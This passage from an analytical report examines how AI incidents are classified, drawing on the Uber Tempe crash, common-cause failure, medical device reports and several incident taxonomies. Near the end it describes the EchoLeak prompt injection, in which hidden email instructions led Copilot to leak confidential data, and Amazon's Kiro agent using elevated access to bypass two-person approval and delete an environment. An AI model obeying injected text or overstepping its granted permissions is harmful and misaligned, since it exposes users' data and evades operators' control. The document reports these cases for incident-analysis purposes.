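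Labels other than these five are possible. A classification for road engineers would put the crash under road design, because the median had a brick path that looked like a walkway, although signs prohibited crossing there. After the crash, the city of Tempe replaced the path with rocks.

Uber and the NTSB found all these countermeasures by studying one crash, without a taxonomy of AI failures. That is some evidence against the strong version of the claim, although most of it comes from simulations of the same crash. It is not evidence against the weak version, because a regulator cannot tell from one crash which of the five problems is most common among companies that test automated cars.

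### Macrae's five domains

Macrae reanalysed the crash to develop a general framework for the risks of autonomous and intelligent systems. He collected 48 reports: 18 documents from the NTSB investigation, seven reviews and blog posts from Uber, and 23 press articles, many of them based on interviews with current and former staff. He first labelled every relevant factor in each report. He then compared and combined the labels into broader concepts, going back and forth until they accounted for all the patterns he had found, and finally compared the result with existing theories of accidents. This produced 24 patterns of failure in five domains:

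- Structural risks come from the way parts of a system depend on each other. Each change of class left the prediction software without a history, so the planning software had no reason to brake early.
- Organisational risks are weaknesses in how people prevent and catch errors, such as the move from two operators to one. Macrae puts gaps in regulation here too.
- Technological risks come from what the equipment can and cannot do. In the three weeks before the crash, Uber's cars reportedly needed a person to intervene every one to three miles.
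- Epistemic risks concern what people know about the system and how they find out. Uber reportedly took several days to review some serious near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement.
- Cultural risks come from shared values and assumptions. Uber's managers reportedly paid great attention to the number of miles driven, and staff had no authority to halt testing when they had a safety concern.

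An investigator can use the framework to trace a technical defect to the reasons for it. According to press reports that Macrae cites, Uber introduced a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride in November 2017 and removed the car's emergency braking a few days later. If the reports are right, the braking rule had a cultural source. An engineer could correct the rule, but the same target might later lead the company to weaken some other safety function.

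The framework's classes overlap, which is a weakness in a taxonomy. Macrae uses action suppression to illustrate patterns in three domains. It is structural because it let a small disruption grow, technological because it dulled the car's response, and organisational because nobody told the operator about it. Two people reading the same report could easily choose different domains. This does little harm when the domains are used as Macrae intends, as complementary ways of looking at a failure, but counting incidents by domain would require stricter rules.

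A single case also cannot show how common the patterns are. Macrae started from a crash, so his material contains no comparison with companies that had the same production pressure and gaps in supervision but did not kill anyone. Some of the 24 patterns may be typical of young technology companies and have little to do with accidents. Other important patterns may be missing because they played no part in the Tempe crash. Macrae calls the framework provisional, partly for this reason and partly because some of the press reports are contested. He finds similar patterns in finance and healthcare, but he chose those examples to illustrate the framework, so they do not test it.

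### Masking, amplification and handover

After a component makes an error, other parts of the system may cancel it, worsen its effects or pass the problem to a person.

Cancelling an error is called masking. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) gives voting as an example. If two of three detectors report a pedestrian, the car brakes, and the third detector's miss has no effect. Masking protects people, but it can also hide a fault from the engineers. Unless the car records the disagreement, they won't learn that one detector is defective and that safety now depends on the other two. Macrae uses "hazard masking" to mean something different, a technical feature that hides a danger, which is always harmful. Uber's software did this when it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

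People can also mask errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, describe a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of these appeared in the final notes, so the clinicians seem to have stopped about 40% of them. In 118 encounters, the system fully mitigated an existing risk. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure within 14 days, and the investigators judged no serious adverse events to be related to the system. An incident count for such a system could depend greatly on whether it covers bad recommendations, bad notes or injured patients.

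Amplification happens when a later step makes the consequences of an error worse. In Tempe, the one-second delay turned a late response into almost none. Macrae draws on older accident theory to explain which systems are prone to this: complex systems, whose parts interact in ways that are hard to predict, and tightly coupled systems, whose parts depend on each other so closely that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. He suggests that both properties may help explain the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs set off a trillion-dollar fall in US share prices that lasted about 36 minutes. The countermeasure is to loosen the coupling, for example with a circuit breaker that stops a failure from spreading.

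Correct outputs can also cause trouble. Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that a model that finds more cases of a disease may send more patients to specialists than the specialists can see. If a model correctly refers 150 patients a week to a clinic with room for 100, the queue grows by 50 a week and patients wait longer, although no part of the system has malfunctioned.

The remaining possibility is a handover to a person who is not ready. Uber's design contained two handovers. It relied on the operator to notice the emergency during the silent one-second delay, and it sounded the alert when only 0.2 seconds remained. The NTSB connects the operator's inattention with automation complacency, the tendency of people to monitor a machine less carefully when it rarely fails. Research the agency reviewed found this tendency in aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring. Improving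 the automation can therefore weaken the human backup. Developers who measure only how often the car fails will not notice this, because the backup matters only when the car fails.

Attention alone does not make a person an effective check. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a randomised study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with AI assistance. When the AI was systematically biased, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the drop. These clinicians were already working on the cases, so a chime that sounds when someone looks away would not have helped them. They needed a reason to doubt the advice and enough time to check it. More warnings may not help either, since clinicians accept alerts less often when they receive many.

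### Common-cause failure

A backup is useful only if it works when the main system fails. In a common-cause failure, several supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a review of the research literature, describes how this happens in software when two or more modules contain a design defect and an external event, such as an unexpected input, triggers it in all of them at about the same time.

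Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. Suppose a car has two detection channels, each of which fails to report a pedestrian with probability *p*. The factor *β* is the share of each channel's failures that have a common cause and therefore affect both. The remaining failures are independent. The probability that both channels fail is then approximately

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

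If *p* is 0.001 and the channels are fully independent (*β* = 0), both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million. If they share 10% of their failures (*β* = 0.1), common causes contribute 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and independent failures add only 0.00000081. The total is about one in ten thousand, roughly a hundred times the estimate for independent channels.

The formula also shows that making the two channels less alike would reduce the risk much more than adding a third. A third channel with the same failure probability would reduce the risk to one in a billion if all three were independent. But the basic beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables every channel, so with 10% shared failures the third channel leaves the risk at about one in ten thousand. Keeping two channels and reducing the shared failures from 10% to 1% would lower it to about one in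 90,000.

Learned components can fail together for several reasons. If two detectors learn from the same images, and those images include almost nobody under an umbrella, both may miss a person who is under one. Detectors may also share weaknesses because their developers started from the same pre-trained model, used the same network design or followed the same labelling rules. Even detectors developed independently may fail together if they rely on one camera and its lens is dirty. Some inputs, such as a person in dark clothes against a dark background, are hard for any detector that works from camera images.

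Engineers also cannot assume that two detectors will expose each other's mistakes. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* calls it naive to think that two diverse classifiers can confirm each other, and notes that most neural networks have no "don't know" output. If both detectors wrongly report an empty road, a program that compares their outputs raises no alarm.

Several groups of researchers have measured how often models fail together:

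- *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) studied neural networks for computer vision. It concluded that developers cannot simply assume independence, even when the networks use different sources of data. The result does not apply directly to combinations of camera, lidar and radar, which differ more.
- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of language models and found that they agreed substantially even when both models in a pair were wrong. Agreement was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and also for more accurate models.
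- *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested programs that AI coding agents had written separately for the same task. On a million inputs, it recorded 429 coincident failures, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The correlation between the errors of any two models was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together.

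The forecasting result probably overstates the problem, although it looks the most alarming. When a surprising event happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, even those who share only the available facts. A high correlation can therefore come from difficult questions as well as from similar training. Shared errors matter more for safety when a better model could have answered the questions correctly.

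Given the finding about accurate models, a hospital that buys the two best models on the market, one as a backup for the other, may get a pair that fails together more often than expected from their individual error rates. A slightly worse model with different weaknesses could be a better backup. To find out, the hospital would have to test both models on the same cases and record the ones that both get wrong.

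None of these measurements gives a value of *β* for two detectors in a car. The coding experiment found 3.7 times as many coincident failures as expected, but engineers cannot apply this ratio to other systems because, for a given share of common failures, it grows as the individual channels become more reliable. Researchers are still working out what to measure. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (October 2026) proposed two new metrics for systems that run several object detectors side by side.

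Uber's choice to switch off the Volvo braking system shows how a common cause can leave a car without its backup. A different company had designed that system, so it was less likely to share the weaknesses of Uber's software. But the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Uber avoided these problems by switching the backup off. After the crash, it moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system takes priority, so that both systems could run together.

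A person who checks a machine's output is a backup, and complacency makes that backup less independent of the machine. Suppose a model is wrong in one case out of 100, and a doctor working without it would misjudge one in 20 of those cases. Together they should fail in one case out of 2,000. If trust in the model leads the doctor to miss half of its errors, they fail in one case out of 200. A hospital that tested the doctor and the model separately would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

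### Device problems and use problems

The Tempe crash involved both a defective machine and a person who did not use it as intended. Medical safety reports allow a rough comparison of these two kinds of problem. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2023 analysis of 266 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about 25 devices that use machine learning. The reports date from January 2015 to October 2021. Two researchers independently classified each report as a device problem, such as a broken part or a wrong calculation, or a use problem, such as a wrong setting or use for an unsuitable purpose. They resolved disagreements by consensus.

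| Kind of problem | Reports with harm to a patient | Reports without harm | Share with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device problem | 33 | 215 | 13% |
| Use problem | 10 | 8 | 56% |

Reports of use problems were 4.2 times as likely to describe harm as reports of device problems. This estimate is rough because there were only 18 reports of use problems (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Device problems still accounted for 33 of the 43 harmful events because they were reported far more often. A regulator who wanted to prevent as many of these injuries as possible would start with the devices, but might read the reports of use problems first.

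The ratio does not show that a user's mistake is four times as dangerous as a defect, because nobody knows how many mistakes and defects occurred in total. A clinician who sets a device wrongly and notices in time has little reason to report it. If harmless mistakes go unreported more often than harmless defects, the true ratio is lower.

Few of the reported device problems were AI errors. One mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 reports, mostly about mechanical trouble such as parts that moved unexpectedly or scans that stopped halfway. Only 25 reports, about 9%, mainly involved an error in how the algorithm processed data. The comparison is therefore mostly between ordinary machine faults and user mistakes in devices that contain machine learning.

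Later studies count more events but do not repeat the comparison. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events for 36 devices (458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death). These totals cannot confirm or refute the ratio of 4.2, because the FDA's category "malfunction" also includes mistakes by users. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the example of a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports, 231 of them labelled as malfunctions in the database. Many of these 231 reports attributed the problem to the user, who in one case had used expired test strips. Researchers would have to read the reports one by one to repeat the comparison.

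It can be hard to tell a problem with a device from a problem with its use. In five of the 266 reports, people having a heart attack used a home heart monitor, which showed a normal heart rhythm. One of them put off going to hospital as a result. The monitor's output may well have been correct, because it detects irregular rhythms and cannot detect heart attacks, which can occur with a normal rhythm. The manufacturer pointed to the instructions and called these events use errors, and the researchers also classified them as use problems.

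That label suggests clearer instructions or better advice for buyers, but someone with chest pain is unlikely to consult a manual, and the word "normal" on the screen is part of the device. If the same five events were classified as a design problem, the obvious countermeasure would be to display a warning with every normal result, saying that the monitor cannot rule out a heart attack.

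## How incidents are classified, and how far the labels can be trusted

Coders are the people who assign labels to AI incidents. They often have less evidence than the researchers who classified the heart-monitor reports, because they work mainly from press articles that describe the harm but leave out the technical cause. Regulators who count the labels also need different coders to label similar incidents the same way. Otherwise, a change in the count may reflect only a change of coder.

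### What the main schemes classify

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm and near harm from AI, hosts several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that nobody had applied any of these schemes to the whole database. They distinguish mainly between schemes that record why an incident happened and schemes that record what harm it did.

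*A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2023) introduced a scheme for classifying causes called Goals, Methods and Failures. It links three lists. The first covers what the system was for, such as face recognition. The second covers how its developers built it, for example with a transformer, the network design behind most language models. The third covers technical causes of failure, such as distributional bias or a change in the world that the model has not been updated to reflect.

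The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of possible AI risks, has a simpler causal taxonomy. It records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and when it arose. A coder can apply it quickly, but it distinguishes poorly between accidents. The Cruise car that hit a bus, the robotaxis that blocked emergency crews and the Teslas that braked for no reason all count as unintentional and as arising in use. The taxonomy can then separate them only by whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, which is hard to decide for a crash like the one in Tempe, where both failed.

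Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that accident investigators use for human error. They divide causes into three groups:

- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. Examples are the training data, the developer's standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
- Contextual factors belong to the occasion, such as an unclear request, a tool that is out of service or a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it.
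- Cognitive errors are visible breakdowns in how the agent handled the task. It may have missed an input, misread it, chosen a bad course of action or carried out a good one badly. The term does not imply that agents think like people.

System and contextual factors lead to the cognitive error, which directly precedes the incident. The groups overlap. For instance, a badly chosen reward is part of the system but also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever group best helps them find a correction. That suits an investigator explaining one incident, but a regulator counting reward problems across a sector would need a fixed rule for classifying them.

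The best-known scheme for classifying harm comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually can't be observed directly and often depends on social norms. It also separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. A coder can usually assign these labels to a car crash or a blackout from a newspaper article, but the labels don't show what needs to be fixed. Ezell and colleagues give the example of two collisions, one after a car braked unexpectedly and one after a car misread a stop sign. Without more context, a coder might assign both the same type of harm and even the same broad technical cause.

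MIT's repository also has a harm scheme, with seven domains and 24 subdomains. Its developers built both MIT schemes to describe risks that might arise. Sidhu and colleagues consider the mismatch between these schemes and records of actual incidents an unsolved problem.

A reporting form determines which facts are available for classification later. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* sets out 29 criteria for such a form. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wants governments to describe incidents in a common way while responding to them under their own laws.

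In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, Avinash Agarwal and Manisha Nene propose classifying AI incidents in telecoms and energy by type, affected system, severity, cause and harm. They also compared the record forms of the AI Incident Database and a similar repository, AIAAIC. Neither had a field for severity, cause or software version. Without the version, nobody can tell whether an incident happened before or after a repair.

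India has since adopted an official standard of this kind. Agarwal's paper lists him as working for the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, which writes India's telecom standards. In April 2026, the Government of India (2026) notified the centre's *Schema and Taxonomy of an AI Incident Database in Telecommunications and Critical Digital Infrastructure* under the Telecommunications Act. The centre planned to extend the approach to other sectors and promote it abroad, according to Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure*. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, has a draft version for broadband cable networks (India's Department of Telecommunications, *Proposed revision in draft new Recommendation ITU-T J.AIID-IBC*, 2026).

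In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classify breakdowns between AI agents and the people who use or encounter them. They selected 695 incidents from 3,754 records in the two repositories and derived 12 failure modes in three stages: while the agent is working, once something has gone wrong, and over long use. For example, "limited visibility" means users can't tell what the agent is doing, and "no timely intervention" means they can see the failure but have no real chance to stop it. An incident can have several modes, and there are 1,142 labels in total, or about 1.6 per incident.

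### One outage in two schemes

Suppose a mobile operator uses a model to forecast traffic, and its software switches off base stations that the model predicts will be idle. One Saturday, a music festival moves to a small town at short notice. The model forecasts a quiet evening, and the software switches off 40 stations. The remaining stations cannot carry the load, and 60,000 people lose service for three hours. A man with chest pain reaches hospital late because his wife can't call an ambulance. The software has no rule to keep a minimum number of stations running. Journalists learn all this, but the operator does not tell them how it built or trained the model.

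A coder who had only the press articles might classify the outage as follows.

| Fact | Agarwal and Nene's classes | Goals, Methods and Failures |
|---|---|---|
| The model forecast mobile traffic | None | Goal: traffic forecasting (known) |
| The operator did not describe the model | None | Technology: regression (potential) |
| The model did not foresee the festival crowd | Cause: AI misconfiguration or human-related AI error | Failure cause: generalization failure, limited dataset (both potential) |
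| The software switched off 40 base stations | Affected system: edge or access network | None |
| 60,000 people lost service for three hours | Type: network disruption or AI mismanagement. Severity: moderate or high | None |
| A patient reached hospital late | Harm: physical | None |
| No rule kept a minimum number of stations running | Cause: human-related AI error | None |

Agarwal and Nene's scheme preserves most of what an emergency planner would want to know but loses the technical explanation. Its four causes are AI misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related AI error. None of them clearly covers failures that occur when conditions differ from a model's training data, which is one of the main ways learned components fail.

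Several of the scheme's classes also overlap. The same outage could be classed as "network disruption", which describes what happened to the network, or as "AI mismanagement", which describes how it happened and includes incorrect allocation of resources. Its severity could be moderate, where the scheme's examples include regional outages, or high, where they include significant disruptions. With two defensible types, two severities and two causes, the outage has eight defensible codings, and two coders choosing among them at random would agree only one time in eight. A rule such as "more than 50,000 people for more than an hour counts as high" would remove the ambiguity about severity.

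Goals, Methods and Failures gives an engineer a better starting point. Its labels suggest that the model may have had too little data and failed to generalise to an unfamiliar situation. But these two labels overlap too, because limited data is a common reason for a failure to generalise, so an analyst who added up the two classes could count one problem twice. The scheme also doesn't record how many people were affected, 60,000 in this case, so a sector regulator could not use it to rank this outage against a smaller one.

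Neither scheme has a class for the failure mode, under-prediction, or for the triggering condition, a sudden crowd. A coder could mention both in the summary of up to 250 words in Agarwal and Nene's full record form, but someone would have to classify events described in free text before counting them.

Wang and colleagues describe an outage that shows what their scheme adds. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was fixing a bug with an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. Agarwal and Nene's scheme would class this as a disruption of cloud infrastructure, probably through misconfiguration. Wang and colleagues class it as "overextension of delegated authority", which points to the much more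 specific repair of giving agents their own, narrower permissions.

This classification was possible because the reports described the permissions. Neither repository has a field for how independently an agent was working, how many actions it took after the last human input, or whether anyone could undo the result. Coders have to look for these facts in the linked articles, which may not include them.

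### Labels for causes that nobody has confirmed

Pittaras and McGregor designed their scheme for incidents with little technical information. Coders begin with what they know best and use it to infer the rest:

1. The coder reads the reports and labels the system's goal, which is usually obvious.
2. The coder looks up earlier incidents in the database with the same goal.
3. People with technical expertise contribute what they know about such systems.
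4. From the reports, the earlier incidents and this expertise, the coder infers which technologies the system probably used.
5. The coder searches the database again, this time for incidents with the same technologies.
6. The coder infers the likely technical causes of the failure.

For each label, the coder marks the passages that support it, explains the choice in a comment, and classes the label as "known" or "potential". The AI Incident Database's *GMF*, the page that defines the scheme's fields, uses "known" for a label that almost certainly applies and "potential" for one that probably does.

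In the worked example, Facebook translated a Palestinian man's Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The reports make it clear that the system's goal was translation, and the coder uses that goal to find earlier incidents in which translation software produced sexist or racist output. One article mentions that Facebook had recently moved to neural translation, which supports the label "neural network". Another passage says that Arabic is hard to translate because it has many dialects. With help from experts, the coder arrives at two causes, distributional bias and limited training data. Both are plausible, but nobody outside Facebook had examined the training data.

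When Pittaras and McGregor reported their first results, expert coders had labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database. On average, each incident had 1.2 goals, 2.4 technologies and 3.8 failure causes. Of the labels, 48.7% were "known" and 51.3% were "potential", meaning they were informed guesses.

Later counts on the database's page suggest that coders guessed more about technologies and causes of failure than about goals. They had marked autonomous driving as the known goal in 37 incidents, while the page shows only three potential goals, each in a single incident. The label "convolutional neural network", a common design for image recognition, was known in 47 incidents and potential in 39. Among failure causes, "generalization failure" was known in 68 and potential in 24, and "distributional bias" was known in 39 and potential in 25. "Limited dataset" was the most frequent potential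 cause, with 26 incidents, but was not among the five most frequent known causes, probably because a journalist can see that a car failed to detect a pedestrian but seldom learns what was in its training set.

Even a "known" label expresses only the coder's confidence, which can be high when nobody has investigated the incident. Coders also consult earlier incidents, so a wrong label can spread. If coders label one translation failure as distributional bias, the next coder will find that label in step 2 and may be more inclined to use it again. After ten such incidents, distributional bias would look like an established pattern, even though the first label might have been a guess that influenced the other nine. An analyst can reduce this risk by counting known and potential labels separately and checking whether the supporting passages come from the incident itself.

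*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unavailable information from unattainable information. A developer's training records are unavailable to the database's editors, but a regulator could demand them. A log that a company never kept, or that someone destroyed, is unattainable. Even with complete records, it may be impossible to know for certain whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Mandatory reporting would therefore leave some causes unknown.

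Some incidents involve no technical failure. When someone uses a deepfake to deceive voters, for example, the software has done what its user wanted. Paeth and colleagues suggest that coders need not apply a failure-cause scheme to such cases. Incidents that last for years are also hard to classify, because the operator may have changed the model several times and each version may have failed for a different reason.

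EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's assistant Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, shows the limits of what outsiders can establish about an incident. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without any action by the user. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had not stopped the malicious text, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the text for a request from its user or had recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. Developers would need to distinguish user requests from other text more clearly in the first case, and change how Copilot responds to attacks it recognises in the second. Investigators would need the activity logs and the model's written reasoning to decide between these explanations, and even the reasoning is not always a faithful account of how a model reached its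 output.

### How often coders agree

If two coders label the same reports independently, the share of matching labels gives a first idea of how reliable the labels are. But some labels will match by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two coders sort 100 reports into device problems and use problems, and agree on 80 of them. If each coder uses the two labels equally often, they would agree on 50% of the reports by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the coders achieved 60% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

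Correcting agreement for chance, as kappa does, matters most for rare classes. Suppose two coders each apply the label "common-cause failure" to 5% of reports. They would agree on 90.5% of reports by chance, mostly because both would leave the label off. If they agree on 95%, kappa is only about 0.47. Coders can therefore agree on 95% of reports and still apply the label rather inconsistently.

Two papers from 2026, one by Wang and colleagues and one by Bajaj, report kappa values for classifying AI incidents. Bajaj's *Evaluation Blindness* tested a six-class scheme for failures of language-model systems, whose classes include infrastructure, integration, and safety and compliance.

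| Study | What the coders decided | Incidents coded twice | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whether to include an incident | 50 | 0.85 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether the agent's autonomy was low or high | 139 | 0.95 |
| Wang and colleagues | Whether each of 12 failure modes applied | 139 | 0.74 to 0.93 |
| Bajaj | Which of six classes applied | 20 | 1.00 |

Bajaj's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the sample had only 20 incidents. Two coders who agree on 86% of incidents in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on all 20. Given the chance agreement of 21% that Bajaj reports, 86% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.82. The sample also left out the class for operational failures, for which Bajaj had found no real incidents. The second coder was an engineer whose paper Bajaj cites, but worked independently,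 using only the class definitions and descriptions of the incidents.

In one difficult case from that sample, a language model invented legal citations, and both coders classified the incident by its consequence, a breach of legal duties, rather than by its mechanism. In another, a Waymo car made an error in unusual lighting, and both coders classified the incident by its named cause, a gap in the tests. They evidently shared a sense of when to classify by consequence and when by cause, but another pair of coders might not, because the class definitions include no rule for choosing between them.

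Wang and colleagues coded many more incidents twice. Agreement was highest on "unclear agent role" (0.93), in which users do not know that they are dealing with an AI or what role it has. It was lowest on "accumulated behavioral drift" (0.74), perhaps because coders have to use an article about one event to judge how an agent's behaviour changed over weeks. The two authors who did the coding had also written the definitions and revised them in more than sixteen rounds, so staff at a regulator who received only the manual would probably agree less often. The two authors then divided the remaining 556 incidents between them, so each of those labels rests on one person's judgement.

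The editors of the AI Incident Database also found that better definitions, examples and questions reduced the differences between coders using the CSET scheme but did not remove them, partly because coders bring different cultural and personal experience to the task.

Pittaras and McGregor propose treating disagreement between coders as information, on the theory that coders disagree most about incidents whose causes are obscure. This is reasonable when the definitions are clear, but if they are vague, as with the two severity levels for the invented outage, coders can disagree about an incident whose facts everyone knows. The proposal to show coders each other's labels might bring in useful expertise, but it would also make agreement harder to interpret, because kappa assumes that coders label incidents independently.

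Inconsistent labels can hide the effect of a countermeasure. Suppose a sector has 100 incidents a year, of which 10 are failures to detect a pedestrian. Coders recognise 80% of these and wrongly give the same label to 5% of the other 90. On average, they will report 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 such failures. If a new rule then halves the true number to five, and nothing else changes, they will report 4 + 4.5 = 8.5. The true number has fallen by 50%, but the reported number falls by only 32%. If the coders also became stricter that year, nobody could separate the effect of the rule from that of the stricter coding. A regulator can guard against this by having the same coders relabel a random sample from both years, without telling them which year each report comes from.

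### Can software assign the labels?

Software could label thousands of reports quickly and without fatigue. Bajaj wrote a program that assigns classes by weighted keywords, and its labels matched Bajaj's own on 49 of 50 incidents. But Bajaj had developed the keywords on those same 50 incidents, 14 of which were composites Bajaj had constructed, so the result does not show how the program would do on new reports. Bajaj presents the result only as a check that the classes can be expressed in words a program can find. The one mismatch involved a financial agent that had made up a tool call. The incident's description contained keywords for two classes, and the program chose the wrong one.

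A language model could handle such descriptions better than a list of keywords, and Bajaj suggests using one as a next step, but its reliability would be harder to measure. Language models tend to make the same errors, so a high kappa between two models that classified the same reports could mean only that they share a mistake, such as classifying every crash of an automated car as a perception failure. Agreement with people who coded a random sample by hand would be better evidence, provided that nobody used that sample to write the model's instructions.

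Such a test would still measure only how consistently coders and models read a report. If the report gives the wrong cause, even careful coders and a model may agree on the wrong label.

### The Minab school strike

In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled system, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. In November, Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* described press reports that cited US officials and blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

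Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

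A coder could complete most of the harm fields today, recording tangible harm that has occurred under the CSET scheme. The cause is harder to classify. Outdated intelligence would be a contextual factor in Ezell and colleagues' scheme, because it concerns the information available on that occasion. Ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI are failures by people and organisations, which Goals, Methods and Failures was not designed to cover. A software defect would be a technical cause, but the press accounts do not establish that there was one.

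Palantir's denial and the press accounts could both be true. A system can recommend a school as a target without malfunctioning if it correctly processes an old record that still lists the building as a military site. Similarly, a lane-keeping system can correctly follow a road marking that no longer applies. Whether anyone calls the targeting software "at fault" depends on whether its job included checking the record's age. Someone filling in a yes-or-no field for "AI failure" would have to make that judgment without recording it.

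The labels "known" and "potential" do not handle competing explanations well. "Potential" means that a cause probably contributed, so a coder who gave each of the three press explanations a 40% chance could not apply the label to any of them. The record would then look as if nobody had proposed a cause. The labels also describe the coder's confidence, whereas a reader of the Minab record would want to know who made each claim, when, and on what evidence. A database could store each explanation with its source and date, list the cause as "disputed" in its statistics, and revise the entry when the Pentagon publishes its findings. The official account would also need a source and date, since the Pentagon would be reporting on its own operation.

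Leaving disputed incidents out of the statistics could mislead anyone who uses them to set priorities. Deaths bring lawsuits, secrecy and reputational damage, so the causes of the worst incidents may stay disputed longest, and a table of confirmed causes could then consist mostly of minor incidents. Publishing the number of disputed and confirmed cases at each level of severity would at least show how many incidents the table leaves out.

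### Stable classes or current ones

A regulator can see whether a type of failure is becoming rarer only if the classes keep the same meaning for years, yet coders need to change the classes to describe new systems. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a technology-based scheme from before the transformer era. But if its owners revised the scheme continually, counts from different years would no longer be comparable.

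Pittaras and McGregor use open lists, to which coders add labels as needed. Suppose coders used "generalization failure" for several years and then introduced a separate label for models that rely on irrelevant backgrounds. Fewer new incidents would get the older label, even if cars and hospital systems failed exactly as before. A fixed list avoids such breaks in the counts, but it forces new kinds of incident into old classes. A coder who applied Agarwal and Nene's four causes to the Kiro outage would have to choose between misconfiguration and human error, and the count would not show the role of inherited permissions.

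Wang and colleagues' results suggest that some classes last longer than others. All 12 of their modes occurred both when the user took part in every step and when the agent worked largely on its own. As autonomy increased, the form of each failure changed more than its class. For example, "no effective repair" might mean that a chatbot's false statement about someone kept coming back after the company had removed it, or that an agent had wiped a disk, leaving nothing to restore. The class describes what the affected people could no longer do, which does not depend on the technology.

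About 65% of the incidents involved low autonomy, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a collection with more independent agents might have produced different classes. However, when they checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had left out, all 23 relevant incidents in it fitted the existing modes. None of the 695 incidents involved an agent acting for several parties with conflicting interests, which they consider the case most likely to need a new class.

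A database can keep its lists of failure modes and harms fixed and let its lists of technologies and causes change. A failure mode like "missed detection" or a harm like "injury" would have made sense in 1990 and will probably make sense in 2040. Each record should state which version of each list the coder used, so that analysts can identify a break in the series. When a list changes, coders can relabel older incidents.

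One person could relabel all 1,505 incidents that were in the AI Incident Database in June 2026 in about 75 to 125 hours with an existing list of labels, or 500 to 750 hours if they had to develop new labels along the way. These estimates are based on Pittaras and McGregor, who needed three to five minutes per incident when suitable labels already existed and 20 to 30 minutes when they had to create new ones. Having two people code everything independently would double either total. But the coders would still depend on what the original articles said, so a field for the number of actions an agent took after the last human approval would stay empty for most of the older incidents.

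## How experience of failures is collected

Relabelling old incidents cannot recover facts that nobody recorded. Whether a fact gets recorded depends on what happens in the days after a failure and on who has to report to whom.

### What gets lost on the way to a record

A failure becomes usable experience only if someone notices it, keeps the evidence, reports it, finds out why it happened, and shares the findings with people who can act on them. Some cases are lost at every step. If 80% of the remaining cases passed each step, only about 33 of every 100 failures would pass all five.

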